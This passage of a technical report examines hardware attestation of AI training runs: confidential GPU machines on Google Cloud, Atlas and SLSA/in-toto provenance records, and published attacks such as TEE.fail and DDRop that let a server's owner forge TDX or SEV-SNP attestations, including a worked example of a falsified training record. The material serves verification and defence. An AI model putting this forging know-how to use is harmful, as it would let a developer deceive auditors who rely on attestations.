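The tests also exposed a bug in Intel Trust Authority, which CENSUS reported to Intel but does not describe. CENSUS advises customers to compare the values in Intel's token with those in the original quote. A customer who skips this step is trusting Intel's online service instead of the hardware.

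### CENSUS's findings in 2026

Some of the problems that CENSUS found were limitations of the early-access version. Others remain:

| Finding in April 2025 | Documentation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combined CPU and GPU attestation did not work on Google Cloud | Intel supports it on "certain" cloud providers but doesn't name them |
| The GPU's report did not cover the driver | Google recommends Secure Boot, which is optional |
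| Google did not publish the firmware's source code | Google's instructions offer the binary and signed measurements, but no source code |
| Driver version 565 crashed the VM, which needed version 550 | Google recommends version 580 or later |
| Customers could create the machine only through an instance group | A single command can create one |

The first row matters most for a training record. In June 2026, Intel still described cloud support in those general terms. A customer should therefore test combined attestation on an A3 machine before relying on it, and may still need a method like the one CENSUS built.

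The firmware problem is only partly solved. deeglaze's *gce-tcb-verifier* describes the firmware as Google's own fork of EDK2, an open-source toolkit. Outsiders can study the public version of EDK2, but without Google's changes they cannot rebuild the firmware binary to confirm what is in it.

### One GPU per machine

Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists two machine types with confidential GPUs. The A3 machine has one H100, and the newer G4 machine has one RTX PRO 6000, from the Blackwell generation. Google does not support clusters of either for jobs that span several machines, so a developer could not use them for the 1,024-GPU run described earlier. An A3 machine is suitable, however, for fine-tuning jobs like PAL\*M's.

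The G4 machine has the newer GPU but weaker attestation. It uses AMD SEV, which is older than SEV-SNP. On SEV machines, according to Google Cloud, AMD's hardware only encrypts memory, while Google's virtual TPM stores and signs the measurements. The verifier therefore has to trust Google for the CPU evidence, much as an AICert user has to trust Microsoft.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a G4 customer who says its product needs hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. But Google classifies the G4 machine's CPU attestation as software-based.

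Lugani and Narjala also report that Google runs Blackwell GPUs with TDX for Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, but Google's list of machines for customers does not include that combination.

Microsoft launched a comparable Azure machine in 2024, with one H100 and an AMD processor that uses SEV-SNP. Microsoft's Azure Attestation service checks the CPU evidence. The SEV-SNP report covers only the launch, so evidence about the kernel and driver comes from a virtual TPM. Microsoft runs this TPM inside the confidential VM, as in VerifiableFL's prototype, and the verifier has to trust the TPM's code. On Google's TDX machine, by contrast, the provider's code inside the VM can be limited to the virtual firmware.

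### Adding the container to the evidence

Google's Confidential Space fills some of the gaps in a training record. It is a locked-down VM image that runs a customer's container and is designed to keep the VM's operator from interfering. Lugani and Narjala announced general support for the H100 in June 2026.

Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists what the resulting token contains. The table compares it with the evidence from an ordinary A3 machine:

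| Part of the training record | Ordinary A3 machine | Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Missing | Hash of the container image |
| Script and libraries | Missing | Covered if they are in the image |
| Configuration | Missing | Command-line arguments and environment variables |
| Dataset | Missing | Missing |
| Checkpoint | Missing | Missing |

The container's code could add the last two. It can request a token with up to six nonces, which Google's service copies into the token. One nonce could come from the verifier, and others could hold hashes of the dataset, the configuration file and the checkpoint. Each nonce can be 8 to 88 bytes, enough for a SHA-256 hash written as text, which takes 64. The token would then connect the container to the checkpoint, but a verifier would still have to read the container's code to learn how it calculated the hashes.

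Confidential Space gives Google a larger role. Google supplies the VM image as well as the firmware, and by default it checks the evidence and signs the token. Customers can instead choose Intel Trust Authority as the verifier, an option Google made generally available in June 2026. Lugani and Narjala do not say whether Intel's token includes the GPU.

A debug version of the image also produces tokens, so the verifier must reject any Google token with debugging enabled. The token's field for the status of Intel's components shows only that they were up to date when Google began rolling out its firmware. In February 2026, Google announced a vulnerability in TDX firmware that it was still fixing, so the verifier should check the date in the token against Intel's current advisories.

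### What the customer has to build

To produce a training attestation on an ordinary A3 machine, the customer has to add the following:

1. **A fixed VM image.** It should contain the kernel, a chosen driver version and the training software on a read-only disk, with remote login disabled. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* instead has the customer log in, install the driver and reboot, which leaves too much unmeasured. With dm-verity, the image's boot settings can include a hash that covers the whole disk, so the runtime registers cover it too.
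2. **A launcher.** It checks the GPU and refuses to start training if the check fails. It also records the container and configuration in register 3.
3. **A data loader.** It hashes each training record after it reaches protected memory, as PAL\*M does.
4. **A recorder.** It hashes each checkpoint and signs the result with a key that a TDX quote certifies.
5. **A restart procedure.** It connects the records from successive VMs.
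6. **Reference values.** The customer publishes the image's expected measurements, with enough source code for an outsider to rebuild it.

Confidential Space provides much of the first two items. The customer still has to write the data loader, the recorder and the restart procedure.

Long runs will need the restart procedure even if nothing fails. Google offers the A3 machine only as a spot VM, which it can reclaim at short notice, or as a flex-start VM, which can run for at most seven days. A 30-day run would need at least five flex-start VMs in succession, each with its own key and quote.

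## Atlas and the recording of attested training in SLSA and in-toto formats

PAL\*M, AICert and Google's Confidential Space each use a different format for their evidence, so a verifier who deals with several developers would need separate software for each format. Publishers of ordinary software already have two related formats for describing how they built a file. The in-toto format defines a general wrapper for signed claims about files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines one kind of claim that goes inside this wrapper, a description of the build that produced the file. A training run resembles a long build, with code and data as inputs and a checkpoint as output.

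### The in-toto statement

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement four fields:

- `_type` identifies the version of the statement format.
- `subject` lists the files that the claim is about, each with one or more hashes and an optional name.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim.
- `predicate` contains the claim itself.

An outer envelope holds a signature over the whole statement, so moving a claim to a different file invalidates the signature.

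Verifiers match files to subjects by hash alone. If a subject lists hashes from several algorithms, a match on any one is enough, so a file that matches only the weaker SHA-1 hash still counts as the subject even when the statement also lists a SHA-256 hash. in-toto leaves the two parties to agree on acceptable algorithms, so a verifier should refuse SHA-1.

### What SLSA provenance records

SLSA divides its provenance predicate into a build definition, which describes the inputs, and run details, which describe one execution:

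| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `buildType` | The procedure, with a document that explains its parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Settings from the user of the build platform |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the platform chose itself |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build used, with their hashes |
| `builder` | The identity of the build platform |
| `metadata` | An identifier for the run, and its start and finish times |
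| `byproducts` | Other files worth keeping, such as logs |

Verifiers must check the external parameters, because the user could have set them to anything, but they don't need to check the internal ones, because SLSA trusts the platform that sets them. A developer who recorded the learning rate as an internal parameter would therefore be telling verifiers to trust it without checking.

The builder's identity represents everything the recipient must trust, including the platform's hardware and staff. SLSA's build levels describe how well the platform protects its records. Level 1 requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a signed record from a hosted service, and level 3 requires a hardened service. An engineer assesses the platform once, and software then checks its signatures automatically.

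This works well against an intruder or a careless employee. But SLSA does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. An AI developer that runs its own build platform could put a valid signature on a false record.

### How Atlas records a model's history

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, at Intel Labs, designed Atlas to reduce that reliance on the platform by running each stage of a model's development in a TEE. Atlas covers data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. It stores its records as manifests in the C2PA format, which photographers and news organisations use to attach a signed history to an image. Spoczynski and colleagues see in-toto as a possible way to specify the order of the stages and who should carry out each one.

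The prototype works with Kubeflow, an open-source tool for running machine-learning jobs, and adds four parts:

- A sidecar, which is a helper container that runs beside the job, hashes the files that go in and out, and writes the manifests.
- A TEE service obtains attestations from Intel TDX and checks the measurements.
- A transparency log stores the manifests and the expected hashes of files and software.
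- A verification service checks files and their histories. In the prototype, this is part of the sidecar.

When a job takes in a file, the sidecar calls the verification service to check it. The service checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with the expected value. It then checks the attested record of the job that produced the file, and finally follows the file's history as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

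At the end of the job, the sidecar signs a new manifest with a key generated in the TEE. The manifest includes the hash of the earlier manifest for each input that passed verification. A fine-tuned model's manifest therefore links back to the manifests of its base model and dataset, if those exist.

The manifests contain file hashes, hashes from the TDX attestation, signatures and timestamps. Anyone who archives a manifest should keep the full TDX evidence with it, because a verifier cannot trace a hash alone to Intel's root certificate.

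### The transparency log

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Atlas uses a modified version of Rekor, the log of the open-source signing project Sigstore. The entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the operator signs the tree's root each time the log grows.

As with the shards of a checkpoint, a few hashes prove that an entry is in the tree, and 20 are enough for a log with a million entries. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains all of an older one, unchanged. If the operator deletes an old manifest, it can no longer produce this proof for anyone who saved an earlier root. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so users have to compare the roots they receive.

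A plain log doesn't check whether its entries are true, though Atlas's version at least rejects manifests that lack valid signatures and attestation measurements. A plain log would also accept two continuations from one checkpoint, such as both versions of record 5 in the earlier example, but a verifier who searched for the run's identifier would find both. A log entry can also help to date a record.

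Atlas's log also supplies the expected values against which the verification service checks files and software. Spoczynski and colleagues treat the log's operator as trusted and expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such services. If the vendor runs the log, an outside verifier should get the expected values from another source.

### What the evaluation shows

The researchers tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the language model BERT and one, run on Intel Xeon processors, for a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Caching cut verification time by up to half.

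Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. They give no running times for the separate tests, so a reader can't tell whether the overhead would shrink in a longer job. In their security analysis, they explain how the design should resist each threat but describe no attempted attacks.

The GPU is outside Atlas's trusted computing base. Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and the GPU but leaves fuller coverage to confidential GPUs. If altered firmware made the GPU return false gradients, the CPU's measurements would still match and the manifest would look normal. PAL\*M's evidence, by contrast, includes a token from the GPU.

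Atlas also hashes whole files, so a file could be swapped between hashing and training, which PAL\*M avoids. Even without a swap, the hash shows only that the job received the file. If a job read only half of a dataset, its manifest would still list the hash of the whole dataset. PAL\*M's multiset hash would differ from the hash for the full dataset.

### A statement for one checkpoint

The following statement describes checkpoint 5 from the earlier ten-checkpoint run, treated here as a fine-tuning job. The real formats require URIs in several fields where the example uses plain descriptions. The hashes are again four characters long.

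```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "checkpoint-5", "digest": {"sha256": "09be"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "Example fine-tuning procedure",
      "externalParameters": {
        "plannedSteps": "10000",
        "learningRate": "0.00002",
        "shuffleSeed": "81"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
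        {"name": "training-code", "digest": {"sha256": "6b1e"}},
        {"name": "base-model", "digest": {"sha256": "2ac9"}},
        {"name": "data-so-far", "digest": {"exampleMultiset": "82a7"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "Example attested trainer"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "run-17"},
      "example_step": "5000",
      "example_previousRecord": {"sha256": "c3d8"},
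      "example_evidence": [
        {"name": "tdx-quote", "digest": {"sha256": "b9f0"}},
        {"name": "gpu-report", "digest": {"sha256": "40d3"}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Each part of the full training claim has a place in the statement:

| Part of the claim | Field | Standard or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, *H* | `subject` | Standard |
| Code, *P*, and base model | `resolvedDependencies` | Standard |
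| Data, *D* | `resolvedDependencies` | Standard field, invented hash name |
| Settings, *C* | `externalParameters` | Standard field, invented setting names |
| Environment, *E* | `builder` | Standard |
| Evidence for *E* | `example_evidence` | Invented |
| Position in the run | `example_step`, `example_previousRecord` | Invented |

SLSA allows the invented setting names because each build type defines its own parameters, but someone would have to write a build type definition for training. SLSA also permits extra fields if their names start with the vendor's name and an underscore, which is why three of the names begin with `example_`.

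Tools must ignore extra fields they don't recognise, so an ordinary SLSA verifier would skip the quote and the GPU report. Skipping them is safe only if the verifier has no other reason to accept the signing key.

### Whose signature it is

A conventional build platform or measured software in a confidential VM could produce the same statement. The two cases differ in how the verifier decides whether to accept the public key.

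With a conventional platform, the verifier keeps a list of trusted keys. SLSA requires the verifier to pair each key with a particular builder, so that GitHub, for example, can sign for its own build service but not for Google's. The signature shows that the key's owner vouches for the record. As with AICert's TPM quotes, the signature is useful evidence only if the developer doesn't run the platform.

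With measured software, the key is new for each session, so it cannot be on a list in advance. The verifier accepts the key because the quote's report data commits to it, as in the method for signing a series of checkpoints. The verifier then relies much less on whoever runs the platform, but has to review the measured code. It pairs the builder with the measurements of a reviewed release instead of with a key.

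### The verifier's checks, in order

1. Hash the checkpoint with SHA-256 and compare the result with the subject.
2. Obtain the quote and compare its hash with the one in the statement. Check the quote's signature, certificates, TCB status and measurements.
3. Recompute the report data from the public key, the run identifier and the nonce.
4. Use that public key to check the signature on the statement.
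5. Confirm that the predicate type and build type are familiar, and that the builder's identity belongs with the measurements in the quote.
6. Check the GPU report, and confirm that the measured software would not have trained without a valid one.
7. Compare the external parameters with the expected settings, and reject any unfamiliar parameter.
8. Compare the hashes of the code, base model and data with independently obtained values.
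9. Follow the earlier records back to the start of the run, and search the transparency log for conflicting versions.

Until step 4, the verifier can't tell who wrote the statement, so it should use the statement only to find the evidence. After that step, the statement's contents are as reliable as the measured code that filled them in.

Step 8 takes more work for a checkpoint from the middle of a run. Nobody will have published the hash of the data up to, say, training step 5,000, so the verifier has to calculate it. As with AICert, the base model may also have no provenance of its own, because a SLSA level applies to one file and doesn't extend to its dependencies.

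### A published format for hardware evidence

A developer could use SCAI (Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity), an in-toto predicate, instead of inventing an evidence field. Melara, who also worked on Atlas, wrote the SCAI specification.

An SCAI report lists claims about a file. Each claim names an attribute and can also give the conditions under which it holds, the object it applies to, and evidence for it. Melara (2022), in *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)*, lists hardware attestation from a TEE as one kind of evidence. In her example, a developer compiles a library inside an SGX enclave. The compiler records an "attested platform" attribute and attaches the hardware attestation, which a user of the library can check.

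For a checkpoint, the developer could publish two statements with the same subject. The SLSA statement would describe the run, and the SCAI statement would contain two claims, one with the TDX quote as evidence and the other with the GPU report. The key in the VM should sign both statements.

SCAI gives evidence a standard location but doesn't specify the evidence's format or the wording of attributes. A general tool could find the quote but lack the expected measurements to compare it with. *SCAI demos*, a repository of sample tools, includes a program that checks claims against evidence under a policy, but someone has to write the policy for training.

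Tools may also use different identifiers for the format. *Simplify SCAI predicate TypeURI* (marcelamelara, 2024) shortened the `predicateType` identifier, but Xygeni's *Attestation format* lists the older, longer one.

### SLSA's draft for attested environments

Version 1.2 was SLSA's current specification in early 2026. SLSA (2025) had released the second candidate for this version for public review in November 2025. Version 1.2 mainly added levels for managing source code, and it has no levels for attested build environments.

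A separate draft does. SLSA's *Build Environment track* is a working draft that the project may change or discard at any time. It proposes three levels above zero:

| Level | Main requirement | Where trust starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed provenance for the VM or container image | The image's signed provenance |
| 2 | Signed measurements of the environment's startup | The cloud provider's host software |
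| 3 | Measurements signed by hardware | The provider's hardware |

Level 2 resembles AICert's use of a provider's virtual TPM. Level 3 is closer to PAL\*M and Atlas, but the draft is inconsistent about what this level requires. According to its overview, level 3 in practice needs a confidential VM and gives evidence of the environment's integrity for its whole lifetime. Under the formal requirements, the hardware only has to measure the initial state, and a TPM is listed as one suitable feature. As with AICert, a TPM alone would leave memory unprotected during the run.

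SLSA's preview of a proposed revision strongly recommends a TEE for level 3 but does not require one. The revision would also add the results of the environment checks to the build's provenance. But the platform itself produces these results, and it may choose whether to let an outside verifier attest the environment. A "level 3" label would therefore not replace the quote for someone who distrusts the developer.

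Both versions put physical and side-channel attacks out of scope, and neither mentions GPUs.

### Where a training run differs from a build

Unlike a software build, which usually runs once and outputs a finished file, a training run saves checkpoints for weeks and may restart several times. SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file as a byproduct, so each checkpoint that matters needs its own statement.

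Restarts fit the format if the developer treats each VM session as a separate build. After the crash in the earlier example, the new VM's statements would list checkpoint 6, with the hash e652, as a dependency. The same method can record a change of settings. If an engineer lowers the learning rate at step 6,000, the first build ends there and a second begins with the new parameters. A single statement for the whole run would give the wrong learning rate for part of it.

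The list of dependencies is a worse fit. SLSA treats it as unordered, so the seed used to shuffle the data has to be among the parameters. SLSA also accepts an incomplete list, even at build level 3. A missing entry may be a minor library in ordinary software, but for a model it could be the dataset that the developer wanted to hide. The measured image therefore has to block network access and every other way for unrecorded data to enter, and the verifier has to confirm this by reading the code.

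SLSA provenance also has no standard place for a cluster's membership list. The Build Environment draft has a heading for distributed builds, with only "TODO" beneath it. A developer could put the list's hash in another invented field or attach the list as SCAI evidence, but two developers working independently would probably produce records that need different tools to read.

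## TEE.fail and attestation forged by the owner of the hardware

Every check described so far assumes that the prover cannot access the keys that sign the evidence. A company that rents a confidential VM from Google is unlikely to get them, because it never enters the data centre. But a company that attests training on its own servers can open one, attach equipment and leave it in place for months without anyone outside the company knowing.

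In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that uses this kind of access to forge attestations. They disclosed it in October 2025, and neither Intel nor AMD has fixed the underlying weakness.

### How encrypted memory can reveal a key

A server with TDX or SEV-SNP encrypts a confidential VM's data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, so the wires between them carry only ciphertext. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and gives its owner access to those wires.

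Server processors use deterministic encryption for this traffic. As Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, the ciphertext depends only on the encryption key, the physical address and the data:

ciphertext = Enc(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. Suppose someone watches one address and sees the ciphertexts 9f, 3c, 9f and 9f. They can't decrypt them, but they know that 9f always stands for the same value. If they also know that the program starts by writing a zero there, they know that every later 9f is a zero. With enough observations, they can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext into data without learning the encryption key.

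Most data varies too much for such a dictionary to be practical. Signing software is more vulnerable, because it reads values from a small set and the secret key determines which ones it reads. Someone who recognises those values can work out the key. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key after observing only one signing operation.

Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs resisted this because their encryption changed with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A confidential VM that trains a language model needs far more than 512 MB, so the older design would not have suited training.

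### What the attack achieved

Researchers had known for years that an attacker could observe a memory bus. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, broke the confidentiality of SGX programs by recording which addresses they used, without reading the data. Chuang and colleagues cite that work as putting the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000, with parts from second-hand marketplaces, and they say a hobbyist could build it. The lower price matters for networks that let anyone contribute a server, but a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run could have afforded either amount.

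On Intel machines, the researchers attacked the enclave that certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key. SGX and TDX both depend on this certifying enclave. The researchers extracted its device signing key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to platforms with no missing security updates.

They could then certify their own attestation key, made outside any enclave, and use it to sign TDX quotes with any contents they chose. The certificates for such a quote chain to Intel's root, and a verifier who looks up the status gets "UpToDate". The machine that produces the quote does not need to support TDX.

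On an AMD processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential VM, but AMD's attestation key did not leak. OpenSSL, a common encryption library, was using the extracted keys. The processor was from AMD's Zen 5 generation and had Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's encrypted memory but does not hide the traffic on the memory bus.

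That is still enough to break the method of signing a series of checkpoints with a key made inside the VM. A prover could start the approved training program, let it obtain a genuine AMD report for its public key, extract the private key from memory, and use it to sign a record for any file. VerifiableFL's original design would avoid this particular theft because AMD's secure processor signs each checkpoint record, so the attacker would have to change the VM's memory and not just read it.

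The researchers also attacked software that people were using at the time:

- **BuilderNet** uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.
- **dstack** is Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX. The researchers ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface with no TEE protection at all, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.
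- **Secret** is a blockchain that keeps contract data private with SGX. They extracted a key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

The dstack case is the closest to AI training. The GPU report was genuine but came from a different computer. Only measured software in the VM can rule out a borrowed report, and the forged quote made that software appear to be running.

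A forged TDX quote can also vouch for a false virtual TPM, so boot measurements from a TPM inside the VM add no protection.

Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. Intel describes WireTap as a passive attack that built a dictionary of ciphertexts, and Battering RAM as an active attack that made two addresses refer to the same memory. Both could expose SGX attestation keys, and Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM could also falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. Keysight puts the cost of WireTap at about $1,000 and of Battering RAM at under $50. TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5, which current servers use, including those with an H100 or B200.

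### A forged record of a training run

Suppose a developer has promised to train only on licensed books but trains on pirated ones, using ordinary servers with confidential mode off. The developer has also extracted the device key from one TDX machine.

The developer can forge a quote containing the measurements of the approved VM image and a commitment to a public key whose private key it holds. It can then use that private key to sign ten checkpoint records that contain the promised configuration, correct links between the records, a multiset hash of the licensed books, and checkpoint hashes from the run on pirated books. Computing the multiset hash requires reading the licensed books once, but not training on them.

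All the verifier's checks pass. The signatures are valid, the measurements match the published image, the dataset hash matches the publisher's value, and the checkpoint matches its record. Yet the full training claim is false in almost every part:

| Part of the claim | What the verifier can still conclude |
|---|---|
| Code, *P* | The approved code exists and reviewers can read it, but it may never have run |
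| Configuration, *C* | The developer chose to report these settings |
| Data, *D* | The hash belongs to the licensed dataset, but the developer may have trained on another |
| Environment, *E* | Intel certified the processor whose key signed the quote, and any GPU report came from a genuine GPU somewhere |
| Output, *H* | The file is the one that the record names |

The record is then about as trustworthy as a signed statement from the developer. It is still somewhat useful because it commits the developer to one account, and replacing the file later would contradict that account. If an independent party stored each record as it arrived, the verifier also knows when the developer submitted it. Without a nonce from the verifier or an independent timestamp, the developer could backdate the whole run.

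Evidence that does not depend on the processor's keys also remains usable. The verifier could load checkpoint 5 with its optimizer state, repeat the next 1,000 steps on the licensed data and compare the result with checkpoint 6, allowing for small rounding differences. In this example the two would not match. The test requires a tenth of the original computation. But if the developer had used pirated books in only one of the ten intervals, a verifier who repeated one interval at random would have a 10 percent chance of choosing that interval.

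Forging quotes for a whole cluster takes more work if the verifier checks for repeated processors. Intel's certificate for a device key includes a processor identifier that the developer cannot change, so if a developer used one stolen key to forge quotes for 128 nodes, the same processor would appear 128 times. But the developer might need only one stolen key, since one dishonest node can change the whole model.

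Intel can revoke a device key if it learns that the key has leaked. A developer that uses the key only for its own records gives Intel no reason to suspect a leak.

### Attacks in 2026

TEE.fail reads memory traffic without changing it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an active attack that makes a server's memory discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. This works because the encryption on these servers does not provide freshness, a guarantee that the data in memory is the latest version.

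The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers describe DDRop as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The parts for one interposer cost $159.

In one TEE.fail demonstration, the attacker is in exactly the position of a dishonest prover. The attacker launches a TDX machine with software they chose and overwrites its launch measurement with that of a trusted machine. When the attacker's machine requests a report, the TDX module returns a valid report with the false measurement.

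The launch measurement was the hardest part of the record to falsify. Software inside the VM extends the runtime registers and fills in the report data, so a rogue program can record the same boot sequence as the approved image and add arbitrary hashes.

DDRop bypasses some defences that would work against TEE.fail. The attacker steals no key, so Intel has nothing to revoke. The report comes from a real TDX machine with its own correct identifier, so a check of that identifier passes.

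TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode protects memory more strongly than the default. It prevents DDRop from tampering with another customer's VM, including an attack that switches the VM into debug mode and copies its memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it does not prevent attackers from changing the measurement of a VM they launched themselves. The mode therefore helps a cloud customer but not someone checking a prover's record. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes DDRop's effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

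Three attacks on AMD processors needed no equipment at all:

- **Fabricked**, which ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, lets a host with malicious motherboard firmware forge SEV-SNP reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says it worked every time.
- **Mior** also forges valid SEV-SNP reports. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), it diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls.
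- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor.

A prover who owns the server can install any motherboard firmware the machine will accept, and so is well placed to try Fabricked. But AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, which makes Fabricked a fault in the product. AMD has released updates for it, and a verifier can require them. No equivalent update exists for TEE.fail or DDRop.

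### Memory on the GPU

An H100 leaves the weights in its memory unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* and Confidential.ai's benchmark paper both say that Blackwell encrypts its memory, but neither tested the encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) contradicts them, stating that both generations control access to GPU memory but store weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow the GPU too much. A verifier should not rely on Blackwell's memory encryption until NVIDIA documents how it works.

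The GPU's memory has some protection because, as Gu and colleagues note, it is inside the GPU's package, where an attacker can't unplug a module and insert an interposer as they could with server memory. No one appears to have published an interposer attack on the memory of an H100 or B200.

This protects the weights from theft more than it protects a training record. A prover who can forge the CPU's evidence doesn't need to attack the GPU, because it can train on an unprotected GPU and present a report from a protected one.

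### The chipmakers' response

Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to prevent TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

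This position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings. But when a prover attests its own training on its own servers, the verifier relies on TDX or SEV-SNP for protection the manufacturer does not claim to provide. The "UpToDate" status shows that the prover installed the latest firmware, but not that it left the memory bus alone.

New hardware could fix the problem, but not soon. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. The researchers call for more work on non-deterministic encryption that can cover large memories. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Changing the ciphertext at every write would address TEE.fail, but to stop DDRop the processor would also need a way to detect stale data.

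### Physical security when the prover runs the building

The poster on TEE.fail advises users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. If the prover runs the data centre, its employees control the doors, cameras and server cabinets, so an outsider cannot rely on its physical security.

Outside inspectors could take over that role, but occasional visits would not be enough. With TEE.fail, the prover can remove the interposer once it has the key, so an inspector who arrives a week later would find an ordinary server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop needs one brief visit to install the interposer, after which the attacker works entirely through software, and that someone could also tamper with a server during delivery.

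Inspectors would therefore have to control a server from before the prover first receives it, or secure it and then replace its keys. Sakurai mentions that SGX has a factory reset that clears platform data someone could later use to forge reports. After a reset, the verifier should accept only quotes that depend on the new keys, since Intel may not have revoked the old ones. Seals or continuous monitoring would then have to show that nobody opened the server during the run.

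### Location checks and lists of approved processors

Chuang and colleagues describe two other defences that companies began to adopt after TEE.fail. A location check shows that a machine is in a secure data centre. A stricter defence is a list of approved processors, which includes only individual chips known to be in safe places.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes a location check called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It links a TDX quote to a TPM on the same host, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM. The design treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, on the grounds that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business by attacking its own machines than it could gain.

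Sakurai's TEE Anchor needs no TPM. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors' permanent identifiers, and the verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation. This takes about five milliseconds for a TDX machine. The method can also expose a quote forged with a key stolen from a second-hand server, because the key comes with that server's identifier, for which the organisation has no certificate.

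Other systems work in similar ways, but they differ in who vouches for the machine:

| System | Who vouches for the machine | If the prover runs the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for cloud providers | AMD identifies the provider | The provider is the prover |
| Google's registry of TDX hosts | Google | Useful unless Google is the prover |
| DCEA | The cloud provider | The prover certifies its own TPMs |
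| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The prover signs for itself |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends on who signs |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Outsiders can witness the machine's location |

Most of these systems give an outside verifier little protection from a prover with its own data centre. A DCEA certificate would correctly show that the machine is in the prover's building, where the prover can attach an interposer. TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. Rezabek (2026) similarly considers cloud providers' own checks sufficient for a customer with a contract but not for parties who do not trust each other.

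An ownership endorsement can still be useful as a warning. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. If that owner is the developer whose training is under examination, the verifier knows that the quote offers little protection against forgery, whereas a quote from an unrelated cloud provider's machine is much stronger evidence. The scheme is at an early stage. The draft dates from July 2026, and Intel has since released a first tool for collecting the machine identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel).

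The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to what a verifier needs, because the prover does not decide alone which machines to approve. According to Sakurai, members may witness a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must vote to add it to a shared registry. Sakurai regards these steps as expensive compared with signing a certificate, but they are worth the expense for a verifier who distrusts the data centre's owner. However, a visit at registration cannot show what the owner does to the server afterwards.

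A list of approved processors has the same limit. It would stop a prover from using a key extracted from a second-hand server, whose processor would not be on the list. But if the approved processors were in the prover's own building, the prover could extract a key from one of them or use DDRop on it, and the resulting quote would carry an approved identifier.

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its records could instead train on machines that an unrelated company owns and guards. The verifier would have to trust that company not to help the developer, which is harder if the company has invested in the developer or depends on it for much of its revenue. If the developer insists on using its own data centre, the verifier needs to combine a quote with independent control of the hardware or with re-runs of sampled training steps.

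## AMD's microcode-signing flaw and the trust placed in hardware vendors

TEE.fail and DDRop require someone to open a server. In September 2024, Google's security team reported a flaw to AMD that an administrator could exploit with software alone, because AMD's processors did not properly check the company's signatures on microcode. Physical security would not have prevented such an attack. AMD and Google disclosed the flaw in February 2025 as CVE-2024-56161.

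### Why the signature check failed

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that determines how the processor carries out some of its instructions. AMD can correct microcode in processors it has already sold by issuing patches, and the processor checks AMD's signature on a patch before loading it. The signature covers a hash of the patch, so the check is sound only if nobody can make a different patch with the same hash.

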